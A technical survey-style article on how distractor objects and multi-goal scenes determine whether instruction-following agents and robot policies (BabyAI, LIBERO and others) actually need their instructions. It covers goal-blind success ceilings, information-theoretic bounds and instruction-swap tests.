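# Multi-goal scenes and distractor objects in instruction-following environments

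## Why a scene with one target makes the instruction redundant

An instruction-following agent is a program that carries out commands given in words, either in a simulated world or with a robot's body. It works in episodes. Each episode begins with a scene, which consists of a set of objects, their positions, and the agent's starting position. The agent then acts step by step until it completes the task or runs out of time. Throughout the episode, it has an observation of its surroundings, such as a camera image, and a goal input, which states what to do. The goal input is almost always a written instruction such as "go to the red ball". The agent's policy is the rule that turns the observation and goal input into actions.

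Developers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, they collect demonstrations from a person or a planning program and adjust the policy until it reproduces the demonstrated actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward when it finishes the task. Both methods score only what the agent does, so if the scene alone determines the right action, a policy that ignores the instruction can score as well as one that uses it.

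### One object or several

BabyAI is a research platform of small grid worlds in which an agent follows commands in a restricted, machine-generated English. Its first release had 19 levels that require different skills. The agent sees a seven-by-seven square of cells in front of it and receives the instruction as text.

One of the simplest levels is GoToObj. According to the Farama Foundation's *Go To Obj*, a documentation page for the current version of the software, the agent is in a single room with no doors or distractors, and the instruction has the form "go to the {color} {type}". Six colours and three types (ball, box and key) give eighteen possible instructions, and the instruction changes from episode to episode. But the only object in the room is always the one named in the instruction, so a policy that walks up to whatever it finds will succeed every time without using the instruction.

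GoToLocal keeps the single room and the eighteen instructions but adds objects. The Farama Foundation's *Go To Local* lists versions with a distractor number from two to seven (its description still includes the phrase "no distractors", apparently left over from GoToObj). The agent can no longer identify its target just by seeing the room. It has to parse and understand the instruction, according to the description of the level in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020).

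Suppose a GoToLocal room contains a red ball, a blue box and a green key, and the instruction is "go to the blue box". The box is the target, the object that satisfies the instruction. The ball and the key are distractors, which *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (2022) describes as objects that the agent must learn to ignore and steer around. Whether an object is a distractor depends on the instruction. If the instruction were "go to the red ball", the ball would be the target and the box would be a distractor. Unlike the GoToObj room, this room is a multi-goal scene, because several different instructions make sense in it and each calls for different behaviour.

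We can compare the two rooms using a goal-blind policy, which sees the scene but not the instruction. In GoToObj, it can do as well as a policy that sees both. In the room with three objects, it has to guess, and if each object is equally likely to be the target, the first one it walks to is right a third of the time. The best success rate any such policy can reach, called the goal-blind ceiling, depends on how many candidates there are and how often each is the target.

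In the Farama Foundation's version of BabyAI's GoToLocal, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the target or runs out of time. A goal-blind policy can therefore visit one object after another and will eventually reach the right one if it has enough steps. It earns less reward for taking longer, since a success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). An agent that needs half of its allowance gets 0.55. The success rate alone can therefore overstate how well an agent follows instructions on this level. The 2022 paper on model sparsity used a stricter rule, under which the agent has to signal that it is done, and doing so in front of the wrong cell ends the episode with a reward of zero, so a policy can no longer succeed just by visiting every object.

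### Objects, candidates and instructions

Adding objects to a scene does not necessarily make the instruction matter. In GoToRedBall, another BabyAI level, the room contains objects of other colours and shapes besides the red ball, but the instruction is always "go to the red ball". The Farama Foundation's *Go To Red Ball* describes the level as one that "has distractors but doesn't make use of language". The agent does have to learn to tell a red ball from a blue ball or a red box, which is harder than walking up to the only object in the room. But it can learn this from the training signal alone, even with blank text, because the red ball is always the target. The room has many objects but only one candidate, meaning an object that some instruction in use would make the target.

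An instruction can be redundant even in a scene with many candidate objects, if the layout indicates which one is the target. BabyAI is a poor example of this because a program generates its rooms afresh, and if the program picks the named object at random from those in the room, the layout gives no clue to which one it picked. Other environments use fewer scenes or different rules, and three of them, along with BabyAI, have shaped much of the work on this problem.

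Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) introduced gSCAN in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. A model receives a command and a symbolic map of a grid world, and learns from demonstrations to output the sequence of actions that carries out the command. The command always identifies exactly one object, and whenever it contains a size word such as "small", the scene also includes a distractor to compare with the target.

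*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) moved the problem into 120 simulated household rooms. The agent sees through its own camera and does chores such as rinsing a mug and placing it in the coffee maker. People wrote the instructions, which include an overall goal and step-by-step directions. The agent learns by imitating a planning program.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by a human operator. It groups the tasks into suites by what changes from one task to the next: the objects, their positions, the goal or a mixture of these.

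An instruction can be redundant even when a scene contains several possible targets, as a comparison of two ten-task LIBERO suites shows. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks start with the same objects in the same places and only the goal differs, so the starting scene does not identify the task. In LIBERO-Object, each task asks for a different object and has its own arrangement of distractors. Each scene contains several things that a person could sensibly ask for, but in the training data each arrangement occurs with only one instruction, so a policy that recognises the arrangement can fetch the right object without using the instruction.

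In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested what robots learn from the two suites, mainly using OpenVLA-OFT. This is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that maps images and an instruction to actions and is usually built on a pretrained vision-language model. They performed an instruction swap, keeping the starting state fixed and replacing the instruction with that of another task possible in the same scene. On LIBERO-Goal, the robot followed the new instruction in 97% of episodes. On LIBERO-Object, it did so in only 0 to 1% of episodes, even though the new instruction named another object in view. In 97 to 100% of episodes, it carried out the scene's usual task instead.

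A model may still follow an instruction it could do without. Xie and Alanwar ran the same swap on π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It matched OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, but on LIBERO-Object it obeyed the new instruction in 28% of episodes, did the scene's usual task in 30% and completed neither in the remaining 42%. That is still far from dependable. In such scenes the training data don't determine whether a model learns to follow the instruction, so something else must, probably the training recipe.

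What forces an agent to read, then, is that the same scene occurs with several instructions that call for different behaviour. That requires several candidates, but several candidates do not guarantee it, and the bare number of objects matters least of all. *RoboFollow* (2026), a robot benchmark whose scenes each support several tasks on purpose, puts a number on the condition:

$$H = \sum_{s} w(s)\,h(s), \qquad h(s) = \sum_{t} q(t, s) \log_2 \frac{1}{q(t, s)}$$

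*w(s)* is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene *s*, *q(t, s)* is the share of those in which the task is *t*, and *h(s)* is the uncertainty about the task within that scene. The result is the average uncertainty about the task, in bits, after seeing the scene. It is zero for GoToObj and GoToRedBall, and also for LIBERO-Object, which has one task per arrangement (log₂ 1 = 0). A GoToLocal room with eight different objects, each equally likely to be the target, gives 3 bits, and LIBERO-Goal, with ten equally frequent tasks in one scene, gives log₂ 10, or about 3.3. *RoboFollow* has 75 tasks in six starting scenes. If each task has the same number of demonstrations, that gives at least 3.6 bits, however the tasks are divided among the scenes.

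The reason to care about this quantity is a short inequality in Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*. Write *v* for what the robot sees, *ℓ* for the instruction and *a* for the action. Then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is how much learning the action reduces uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known, so it cannot exceed the uncertainty that the image leaves, which is the right side. If that uncertainty is zero, the demonstrations contain no link between words and actions beyond what the image already accounts for, and a policy cannot learn one from them. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Lian and colleagues blame the way people usually collect robot data. An operator repeats one task in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in view nearly always appears with the instruction "open the cabinet".

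The inequality holds in only one direction. If a dataset pairs each scene with five phrasings of the same request, uncertainty about the wording increases, but the correct action stays the same and the agent still doesn't need to read the instruction. *RoboFollow* avoids this problem by counting tasks rather than sentences.

### Success without obedience

Success rates alone can fail to distinguish an agent that reads its instructions from one that recognises its surroundings. *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), which tests how humanoid robots use tools, includes a fixed scene in which Nvidia's robot model GR00T N1.7 had to pick a tool and break blocks of ice. It succeeded 77% of the time with the original instruction, 70% with a paraphrase, and 84% with the sentence "The weather is nice today". Each training scene determined its task, so the instruction added little information, and the higher score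 need not mean that the weather sentence helped.

In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy given a string of meaningless letters as its instruction made nearly the same movement as it had with the real instruction, picking up the salad dressing and trying to put it in the basket. Lian and colleagues trained a goal-blind policy by hiding the instruction from a VLA during training. On 24 household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it reached an average success rate of 44.6%, against 47.8% for the version with instructions. Most of that 47.8% therefore does not measure how well the robot follows commands.

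If the scene always determines the task, ignoring the instruction is efficient, and the robot still does what its user wants as long as that is the task the training data paired with the scene. But instructions are meant to let a person ask for something else, and new words cannot redirect an agent that infers its goal from the scene. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, call this failure a "scene shortcut". They asked six VLAs for a different object in a familiar LIBERO scene, and three of them, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA, sent the arm to the place where the scene's original task had always taken it.

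In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) examined the internal activity of five VLAs and found that all five encode the instruction they receive. But four of the five rely on it less than on vision when the scene alone reveals the goal. Finding the instruction inside a model is therefore weak evidence that it controls the arm. Showing that it does requires observing the model's behaviour when the instruction conflicts with its habitual action.

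*InstructMove* (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction given to π0.5. The robot could use the new instruction to find a different visible object, but when the instruction had no valid target, it often grasped something anyway. Language could therefore influence which object the robot chose without fully controlling whether it grasped at all. A success rate under ordinary instructions would not have revealed this difference.

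An experimenter cannot run the first of these tests, the instruction swap, in a room with one object. The swap needs a second instruction that is valid in the same scene, and GoToObj has none. The experimenter can still delete the instruction or ask for something that is not there.

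## How the number of candidate targets limits a policy that ignores the instruction

### The best blind guess

The one-in-three guess in the room with a ball, a box and a key generalises. If a scene contains *k* objects, each equally likely to be the target, and the first object the agent picks up decides whether it succeeds, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed at most 1/*k* of the time, however it chooses. This goal-blind ceiling is 50% with two candidates and 12.5% with eight.

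When some objects are the target more often than others, the best blind guess is the commonest target. Let *w(s)* now stand for the share of test episodes that start from scene *s*, and *q(t, s)* for the share of those in which the target is *t*. The ceiling is

$$C = \sum_{s} w(s)\,\max_{t} q(t, s)$$

and the effective number of candidates is 1/*C*.

In a scene with four possible targets, a mug might be the target in 70% of episodes and a bowl, a spoon and a plate in 10% each. A policy that always fetches the mug succeeds 70% of the time, so the effective number of candidates is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Someone who assumed a chance rate of 25% because there are four objects would mistake that 70% for strong evidence that the agent reads the instruction. In gSCAN, too, the chance rate depends on the rules for choosing targets and distractors, and can't be calculated from the number of objects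 alone.

A trained goal-blind policy may still fall short of the ceiling. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrations, including how often each object is fetched, so a goal-blind imitator may fetch the mug in 70% of episodes and each of the three other objects in 10%. It then succeeds with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², which is 52%. The score of any goal-blind policy is therefore only a lower bound on the ceiling.

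Because *C* is an average over scenes, it doesn't show how much they differ in difficulty. If half the episodes have one candidate and half have four equally likely ones, the ceiling is 62.5% and the effective number is 1.6, although the average scene has 2.5 candidates. The ceiling is also calculated from the test episodes alone. Asking for each object equally often at test time lowers it to 25% in the mug scene, but if the mug remained the usual target in training, the policy still learned in a setting where fetching the mug was usually correct.

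For the same reason, having several feasible goals in a scene does not by itself lower the ceiling for a policy that ignores the instruction. *InstructMove* calls an episode "text-indispensable" if it has at least two feasible goals and only one matches the instruction. A level like GoToRedBall meets that definition as long as the agent could also reach the other objects, yet its ceiling is 100% because the target is always the red ball. *InstructMove* also requires different objects to be the target about equally often, and this second condition lowers the ceiling.

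The 1/*k* result also depends on the agent having only one attempt. An agent that may try *m* of the *k* objects before the episode ends has a ceiling of *m/k*, which reaches 100% if it may try them all. Robot benchmarks differ in how they treat extra attempts. *Veo-Act* (2026), which adds video models to VLAs, counts an episode as a failure of instruction following if the robot reaches a wrong object first, even if it reaches the right one later. *OA-WAM* (2026) is more lenient in one test, where the robot must put a newly requested object in a basket. The main score counts a trial as a success even if the original object ends up in the basket too. A robot that always put both in would get full marks without using the instruction, so it matters that the paper also reports, for two of its models, how often only the new object ended up there.

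### What the instruction is worth in bits

The inequality from *LangForce* caps *I(ℓ; a | v)*, the link between words and actions that a policy can learn, at *H(ℓ | v)*. With *k* equally likely instructions, the cap is log₂ *k* bits, so four candidates give at most 2 bits. The demonstrations reach this cap when each instruction calls for visibly different behaviour, because an observer could then infer the instruction from the actions.

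For the mug scene the entropy is about 1.36 bits, the same as for 2.6 equally likely targets. That is well above the effective number of 1.4, because entropy gives more weight to rare targets than the ceiling does. The gap is much larger if one object is the target half the time and 64 others share the other half equally. The entropy is then 4 bits, the same as for 16 equally likely targets, but a goal-blind policy still succeeds in half the episodes, compared with about 6% for 16 equal targets. The ceiling *C* is never below 2 to the power −*H*, so low entropy guarantees a high ceiling, but the ceiling can also be high when entropy is high.

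Synonyms also inflate the entropy, as with the five phrasings of one request mentioned earlier, and a short calculation separates out their share. Let *g* be the task that an instruction asks for, whatever its wording. Then the uncertainty about the instruction splits into two parts:

$$H(\ell \mid v) = H(g \mid v) + H(\ell \mid g, v)$$

The first term of the sum is uncertainty about the task, and the second is uncertainty about how someone will phrase it. The correct actions depend on the wording only through the task, so *I(ℓ; a | v)* cannot exceed *H(g | v)*. Four equally likely targets with five phrasings each give log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of uncertainty about the instruction, but only 2 of those bits can affect what the agent should do. One target with twenty phrasings also gives 4.3 bits, but none of them can affect what the agent should do.

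Existing training sets contain this pattern. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the block-handling tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Each task has one fixed goal, and the instruction templates only paraphrase it, so the words never have to distinguish one object from another.

Training a policy on paraphrases can make it robust to rewording without making it ignore the instruction. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenVLA, an earlier version of the OpenVLA-OFT model described above, on 210 phrasings of the ten LIBERO-Spatial instructions. Before this training, rewording an instruction cut the model's success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. Afterwards, rewording caused no measurable drop, while a control model with the same extra training on the original sentences still lost 32 points.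 When given another task's instruction, OpenVLA did the scene's original task in 2.4% of episodes before the extra training and 2.8% after, so it had not learned to ignore the instruction. The experiment could hardly have detected an increase in dependence on the instruction, though, because OpenVLA already almost never did the original task when given the wrong instruction.

### How little the training loss changes

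The same inequality puts a limit on how much a model's training loss can improve when it reads. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, work this out in an appendix. They take the loss to be the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the demonstrated action. A model that sees both image and instruction can get this down to *H(a | v, ℓ)*, the uncertainty about the action that remains when both are known. A vision-only model can get it down to *H(a | v)*. The difference between the two is by definition the mutual information *I(ℓ; a | v)*, which cannot exceed *H(ℓ | v)*. If that entropy is at most some small number ε, then

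$$L_{\text{full}} \le L_{\text{vision}} \le L_{\text{full}} + \epsilon$$

where *L* stands for the lowest loss each model can reach. So when the image nearly settles the instruction, a policy that never reads can come within ε of the best loss possible.

Xu and colleagues expect ε to be small in most robot datasets, because a demonstration contains many images but only one instruction, and images from demonstrations of different tasks seldom look alike. They also argue that training will tend to produce the vision-only solution, because it is simpler and barely increases the loss. This does not follow from the inequality, which compares the best achievable losses and does not determine which solution a particular model learns.

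Models trained on the same suite can differ in how much they depend on the instruction. In LIBERO-Object, the arrangement of objects determines the task, so a model can't lower its training loss by reading the instruction. When Li, Tan and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT the wrong instruction there, it still did the original task in 96.4% of episodes, compared with 98.0% with the right one. The older OpenVLA fell from 87.6% to 1.2%, so it was sensitive to the instruction even though it didn't need it to identify the task. The two models share a backbone but produce actions differently, and OpenVLA-OFT also receives a second camera image and the position of the robot's joints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

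Even in a scene with several equally likely targets, the improvement in loss is small, because the instruction resolves one choice and the loss is an average over every action. Let *hₜ* be everything the agent has seen and done before action *aₜ*, and *s* the starting scene. For an episode of *T* steps,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\ell; a_t \mid h_t) \le H(\ell \mid s)$$

The instruction can add no more information to the actions in total than the initial uncertainty about the target, however long the episode lasts. With *k* candidate targets, that uncertainty is at most log₂ *k* bits, so the average over *T* steps is at most (log₂ *k*)/*T* bits per step.

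Suppose an agent starts midway between a ball on its left and a box on its right and needs 50 steps to finish. The instruction provides 1 bit of information, which helps predict only the first action, when the demonstrator turns left or right. After that, a goal-blind policy can infer the target from the agent's heading, so it predicts the other 49 actions as well as a policy that uses the instruction. Averaged over the episode, the instruction's contribution is 0.02 bits per step. If the demonstrator's movements also contain half a bit of unpredictable jitter at each step, the loss is 0.50 bits per step for the policy that uses the instruction and 0.52 for the goal-blind policy. Yet with perfect execution, the policy that uses the instruction succeeds every time, while the goal-blind policy succeeds half the time.

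Adding candidates lowers the ceiling quickly but increases the loss only slowly:

| Candidates in the scene | Goal-blind ceiling | Effective number | Entropy in bits | Most that reading can save per step, over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, equally likely | 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.02 bits |
| 4, at 70, 10, 10 and 10% | 70% | 1.4 | 1.36 | 0.027 bits |
| 4, equally likely | 25% | 4 | 2 | 0.04 bits |
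| 8, equally likely | 12.5% | 8 | 3 | 0.06 bits |

A training curve is therefore poor evidence that a model follows instructions. Lian and colleagues compared losses on two large collections of real robot demonstrations, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. A model that never saw the instructions reached an action loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for one that did. They call these losses comparable, which understates the difference, and the loss is a squared error that can't be converted into bits. But the models differed much more in behaviour. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks that look different from the training images, the vision-only model almost never succeeded, while a model of the same design with instructions averaged 55.2%. Part of that gap may be because the vision-only model coped badly with unfamiliar images, as well as not knowing what to do.

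This dilution is specific to imitation learning, where every action counts in the loss. Reinforcement learning scores the outcome of the episode, so in the example of the ball and the box, learning to read the instruction doubles the agent's average reward, however many steps the episode takes. The agent still has to discover that one early turn determined the outcome.

### Measuring dependence on the instruction

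The most direct way to estimate the ceiling is to train a goal-blind policy and measure its performance. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) argued for this kind of instruction ablation in *Shifting the Baseline*, when many papers compared their agents only with random behaviour or the most common answer. They retrained published models with one input replaced by zeros, which leaves the architecture and number of parameters unchanged.

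In one of their tasks, an agent in a simulated kitchen had to approach the fridge, the microwave or the garbage can. In kitchens from its training set, the full model succeeded 77.7% of the time, and an agent that took 100 random moves succeeded 2.2% of the time. A model retrained to see the kitchen but not the question reached 35.6%, close to the one in three expected from a policy that ignores the question if each object is the target equally often. Most of the gap between 2.2% and 35.6% therefore reflects skill at finding the objects, and comparing the full model only with the random agent would overstate how much it uses the question. In another task, an agent had to move towards an object to answer a question about it. The version without language ended 4.11 metres from the target on average and the full model 4.17, so language gave no measurable benefit.

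Training a model without the instruction can also correct a wrong guess about the number of candidates. The vision-only model that Lian and colleagues trained succeeded in 90.2% of episodes on LIBERO-Spatial, where each scene contains two black bowls and the instruction says which to pick up. Counting the bowls would suggest a ceiling of 50%, but the result implies that the effective number of candidates is at most 1.1. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, the same model succeeded in 9.8% of episodes, almost exactly one in ten.

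This method measures how much the environment requires the instruction. It compares two separately trained models, so it cannot show whether the model given instructions uses them. The goal-blind model may also do poorly because its training went badly, which would make the environment seem to require the instruction more than it does.

Removing the instruction from a trained model at test time to test whether it uses language takes much less compute, but the result is hard to interpret because a blank instruction is also an unfamiliar input. The model may fail because it has never seen one, which would look like dependence on the content of the words. Or it may fall back on its usual behavior in that scene, which would look like indifference to language even if it follows real instructions. Li, Tan and colleagues point out that a blank prompt therefore cannot distinguish a model that never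 uses the instruction from one that uses it when it is present.

In the *InstructMove* test of π0.5, the robot reached the requested object in 74 scenes with the original instruction and in 72 with a swapped one, which suggests that it uses the instruction. Testing it only with a blank instruction would have been misleading, because it still reached some object in all 100 scenes and lifted one in 64, as if it ignored words.

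An instruction swap avoids blank text by using another sentence of the kind that the model knows. The simplest version keeps the old definition of success and checks whether the robot still does the original task. Li, Tan and colleagues turn this into a "language share":

$$\text{language share} = \frac{S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{wrong}}}{S_{\text{correct}}}$$

where *S* is the success rate on the original task under the correct or the wrong instruction. OpenVLA-OFT scored 96.8% and 74.4% on LIBERO-Spatial, a language share of 23%. The authors treat the figure as an upper bound on how much of the success needs the instruction, since a wrong instruction can actively lead the robot astray. It may have been able to do the task from the scene alone and still have failed because it obeyed, or half obeyed, the new words.

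The score also depends on what the replacement instruction asks for. *MESA* (2026), a robot benchmark with widely varied starting scenes, gave π0.5 instructions drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Success dropped substantially, and the remaining successes came only when the robot guessed the right instruction. This is good evidence that the scene alone does not reveal the task. But a random instruction may name something that is not in the scene, so the drop does not show that the robot would follow a new instruction it could carry out.

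The experimenter has to score the new task to find out whether the robot follows the changed instruction. A fall in success on the old task, or a change in the robot's movements, is weaker evidence. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, a 2026 paper on several robot policies, changing the instruction affected performance, but the robots still mostly went to the original object and picked it up. Any test that measured only sensitivity to language would have counted them as following the new instruction.

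Li, Li and colleagues use a stricter swap. They replay the same starting state under *k* instructions, each naming a different one of the *k* candidates, and count the state as a success only if the robot chooses correctly every time. The robot's choice is the first candidate it moves by at least 5 centimetres, so it can get credit for a correct choice even if it later drops the object. A policy that always chooses the same candidate from a given state scores zero, because it is right under only one instruction. A policy that chooses at random each time gets all *k* right with probability (1/*k*)ᵏ, which is one in four for two candidates and one in 27 for three.

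Ten robot policies passed this test on 3.9% of 1,000 starting states, against 16% for a chooser that could not see the instruction. Strong preferences for particular objects would produce a score below the blind chooser's. An agent built on GPT-6 passed on 88%, so the instructions were clear enough and the tasks were possible. The measure's weakness is that it gives no credit for following only some of the instructions. A robot that obeys two instructions out of three scores zero, the same as one that obeys only the instruction naming the object it tends to choose anyway.

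A chance-corrected score puts results from scenes with different ceilings on one scale:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{S - C}{1 - C}$$

Here *S* is the success rate and *C* is the goal-blind ceiling. The score is 0 for the best goal-blind policy and 1 for a perfect agent. In the mug scene, an agent that succeeds 76% of the time has a corrected score of 0.2. Wrongly setting *C* to 25%, by counting objects, would have given a score of 0.68.

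The corrected score can understate how well a robot chooses its target if the robot handles objects poorly. The ceiling is the score of a goal-blind policy that carries out its choice perfectly, so an agent that chooses well but drops objects can score no better than one that guesses. In the category task of *InstructMove*, with one target among six objects, GR00T N1.7 lifted the right object in 17% of episodes. That is the ceiling for six equally likely targets, so the corrected score is almost exactly zero. But its gripper came close to the right object in 76% of episodes. Coming close is an easier test, since an arm can pass near several objects on its way, and the ceiling for it may be higher than one in six. Even so, the robot seems to have had trouble mostly with gripping. Where the data allow, it is better to apply the correction to the choice of object and report task completion separately.

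### One task with and without words

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, built a small task with a known limit on how well a policy can do if it ignores the instruction, and ran it both with and without instructions. The agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid containing eight objects, four each of two types. The types differ in colour or shape but never both. In each episode, the program picks one type at random as correct. The agent earns 1 point for each correct object it collects, and the episode ends when it has collected all four or touches a wrong one.

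The room has eight objects but only two candidate types, so the instruction, which names the correct type (such as "red square"), provides 1 bit of information. A perfect agent that uses the instruction earns 4 points every time. Without the instruction, the best an agent can do is choose a type and stick to it. Half the time the first object is wrong and the agent earns nothing. Otherwise, that object and the other three of its type are correct and the agent earns 4, so its average is 2.

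A random baseline would also be misleading here. An agent that picked up objects at random, without sticking to a type, would average 0.8 points. It could more than double that score without using the instruction, by learning that the first success reveals what to collect next. Only an average above 2 shows that an agent is using the instruction.

This limit depends on the rule that ends the episode at the first mistake. The agent receives its latest reward as an input, so it can tell whether an object was correct. If mistakes had no consequence, an agent that ignores the instruction could touch one object, see whether it earned a point and then collect the right four, provided 40 steps were enough. Its ceiling would rise to 4, and the instruction would at most save it a little time.

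Hill and colleagues were instead testing whether language was the reason their agents coped with combinations of colour and shape that they had not met in training. They trained one agent with instructions and one without on half of the combinations and tested both on the other half. To make the comparison fair, they counted only episodes in which the first object was correct. The agent without language did somewhat worse on both halves, but the difference shrank to almost nothing with more training, and both agents did far better than chance on the new combinations. However, the filter removes the episodes in which lacking the instruction lowers the score. In the remaining episodes, the agent has already learned from the first object which type to collect, so the near-equal scores are evidence about how the two agents recognise objects, not about the gap between 2 and 4 points.

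## BabyAI: levels with and without distractors

Hill and colleagues ran one task with and without words. BabyAI allows a looser comparison on a larger scale. Its easiest levels change the objects and the instruction in small steps, and several teams have measured how much training each level takes. Lahlou, Willems and colleagues (2018) built the platform as a step towards agents that people could teach interactively. No human teacher could give hundreds of thousands of lessons, so the team recorded how many demonstrations or practice episodes an agent needed and how often it succeeded.

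### Rooms, instructions and demonstrations

A BabyAI world is either a single room or several rooms joined by doors, usually in a three-by-three layout. It contains balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. The agent's seven-by-seven view gives three numbers for each cell: the type of object, its colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. The agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick up or drop an object, and open or close a door.

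The instructions are in Baby Language, a small formal grammar that reads like simple English. It has four kinds of command: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, and put one object next to another. A command describes an object by its type and colour, and sometimes by its position relative to the agent, as in "the ball behind you". Harder levels join commands with words such as "then" and "after".

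A program called the verifier checks whether the agent has carried out the instruction. It accepts any object that fits the description, so going to any red door satisfies "go to a red door". Another program, the bot, produces demonstrations by breaking an instruction into subgoals and completing them in order. Researchers can use it to generate a million demonstrations of a level without human help.

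Lahlou and colleagues defined the 19 levels by which of 13 competencies they require. The competencies include crossing a room, ignoring distractors, understanding each kind of command, and unlocking a door that the instruction doesn't mention. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the list for 16 of the levels. In that list, GoToObj requires only crossing a room, although its instruction varies. GoToLocal requires everything that GoToRedBall does plus understanding "go to" instructions, so by this list the two levels differ only in the language they require.

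### Six single-room levels

| Level | In the room | Instruction | Does the agent need it to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj | One object | Varies: 18 descriptions | No |
| GoToRedBallGrey | A red ball and grey objects | Always "go to the red ball" | No |
| GoToRedBall | A red ball and objects of other colours and shapes | Always "go to the red ball" | No |
| GoToLocal | Several objects | Varies: 18 descriptions | Yes |
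| PickupLoc | Several objects | Varies, and may include a location | Yes |
| PutNextLocal | Several objects | Varies, and names two objects | Yes |

The distractors in GoToRedBallGrey are all grey "to reduce perceptual complexity", according to the Farama Foundation's *Go To Red Ball Grey*, so an agent only has to find the object that isn't grey. A GoToRedBall room still contains exactly one red ball, as *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) specifies, but it may also contain a red box or a blue ball, so the agent has to combine colour and shape. These perceptual distractors make the target harder to recognise, but the agent still doesn't need the instruction because the target is always the red ball.

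Even when the instruction also varies, the agent may not need it. The current software contains 96 BabyAI environments, according to EnvPool's *Minigrid*. One of them, GoToRedBlueBall, is not among the original 19 levels. Its instruction names either a red or a blue ball, and the room contains other objects. But the room only ever has one red or blue ball, so the agent does not need language, as the Farama Foundation's *Go To Red Blue Ball* notes. It can learn to approach whichever of the two is there.

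In GoToLocal, any object in the room can be the target, so the distractors make the instruction necessary as well as testing perception. The names of its variants give the room size and the number of distractors. For example, GoToLocalS7N4 has a room size of 7 and a distractor setting of 4, as confirmed by the Farama Foundation's *optimal v0*, a page about a set of demonstrations. Among the variants the Farama Foundation lists, size 5 comes only with two distractors, while size 8 comes with every number from two to seven. Only the larger rooms therefore let an experimenter change the number of distractors substantially without also changing the room size.

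PickupLoc adds location to the object descriptions. If the room contains two red balls, "the red ball in front of you" identifies one of them relative to the agent's starting position, which the agent has to remember after it turns around. PutNextLocal names one object to move and another to put it beside. Eight different objects allow 8 × 7 = 56 such commands, or 5.8 bits of uncertainty, compared with 3 bits when the agent only has to go to one of them.

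### When several objects fit the description

The verifier accepts any door of the requested colour, which lowers the effective number of candidates. Suppose a room has three red doors and one blue door, and the program picks a door at random and generates an instruction to go to a door of that colour. A goal-blind policy that always goes to a red door succeeds three times out of four, so the effective number of candidates is about 1.3 (1 / 0.75) rather than four.

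The same thing happens with balls, boxes and keys. Suppose a program fills a room with eight objects, choosing each one at random from the eighteen combinations of colour and type, and then names one of the eight at random. All eight objects differ in only 16% of such rooms. An agent that has one attempt and doesn't know the instruction does best by guessing the most common description in the room, which is right 25% of the time on average. The effective number of candidates is therefore about four, half the number of objects.

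An agent can also often succeed by using only part of the instruction. In these rooms, an agent that understands only the colour word and picks at random among the objects of that colour succeeds 72% of the time. One that understands only the type word ("ball", "box" or "key") succeeds 47% of the time. Colour narrows the choice more because there are six colours but only three types.

To expose partial reading, a room needs a competing distractor, an object that an agent would take for the target if it missed or misread one part of the instruction. For "go to the red ball", a red box is a competing distractor for an agent that ignores "ball". In 44% of the random rooms, no object of another type shares the target's colour, so the type word makes no difference. A high score on GoToLocal is good evidence that an agent uses both words only if the score is well above what an agent could achieve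 using either word alone.

### What each level costs to learn

Lahlou and colleagues counted a level as solved at 99% success. Their baseline agent encodes the instruction and the view with separate networks, then combines them in "FiLM" layers, where the encoded instruction rescales and shifts the visual features. The ranges below reflect statistical uncertainty.

| Level | Demonstrations needed (thousands) | Reinforcement-learning episodes needed (thousands) |
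|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | 8.4–12.4 | 15.9–17.4 |
| GoToRedBall | 49.7–62.0 | 261–334 |
| GoToLocal | 148.5–193.2 | 903–1,114 |

Replacing the grey distractors with coloured ones multiplies the demonstrations needed by between 4 and 7, and the reinforcement-learning episodes by between 15 and 21, even though language plays no part in this step. Moving from GoToRedBall to GoToLocal multiplies both by only about 2.5 to 4, but it adds more demonstrations, about 87,000 to 144,000 compared with 37,000 to 54,000 for the first step. We therefore need the rules of the levels, and not just these figures, to tell which step made the instruction necessary.

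Longer episodes do not explain why GoToLocal needs more demonstrations than GoToRedBall. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) reports that demonstrations average 5.0 steps on GoToLocal and 5.4 on GoToRedBall. But GoToLocal has eighteen kinds of target instead of one. Dividing its demonstrations evenly among them gives roughly 8,000 to 11,000 for each, far fewer than GoToRedBall needed for the red ball alone, so the agent evidently reused much of what it learned about one object for the others. The extra demonstrations teach the agent both what the words refer to and how to recognise seventeen more kinds of object, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

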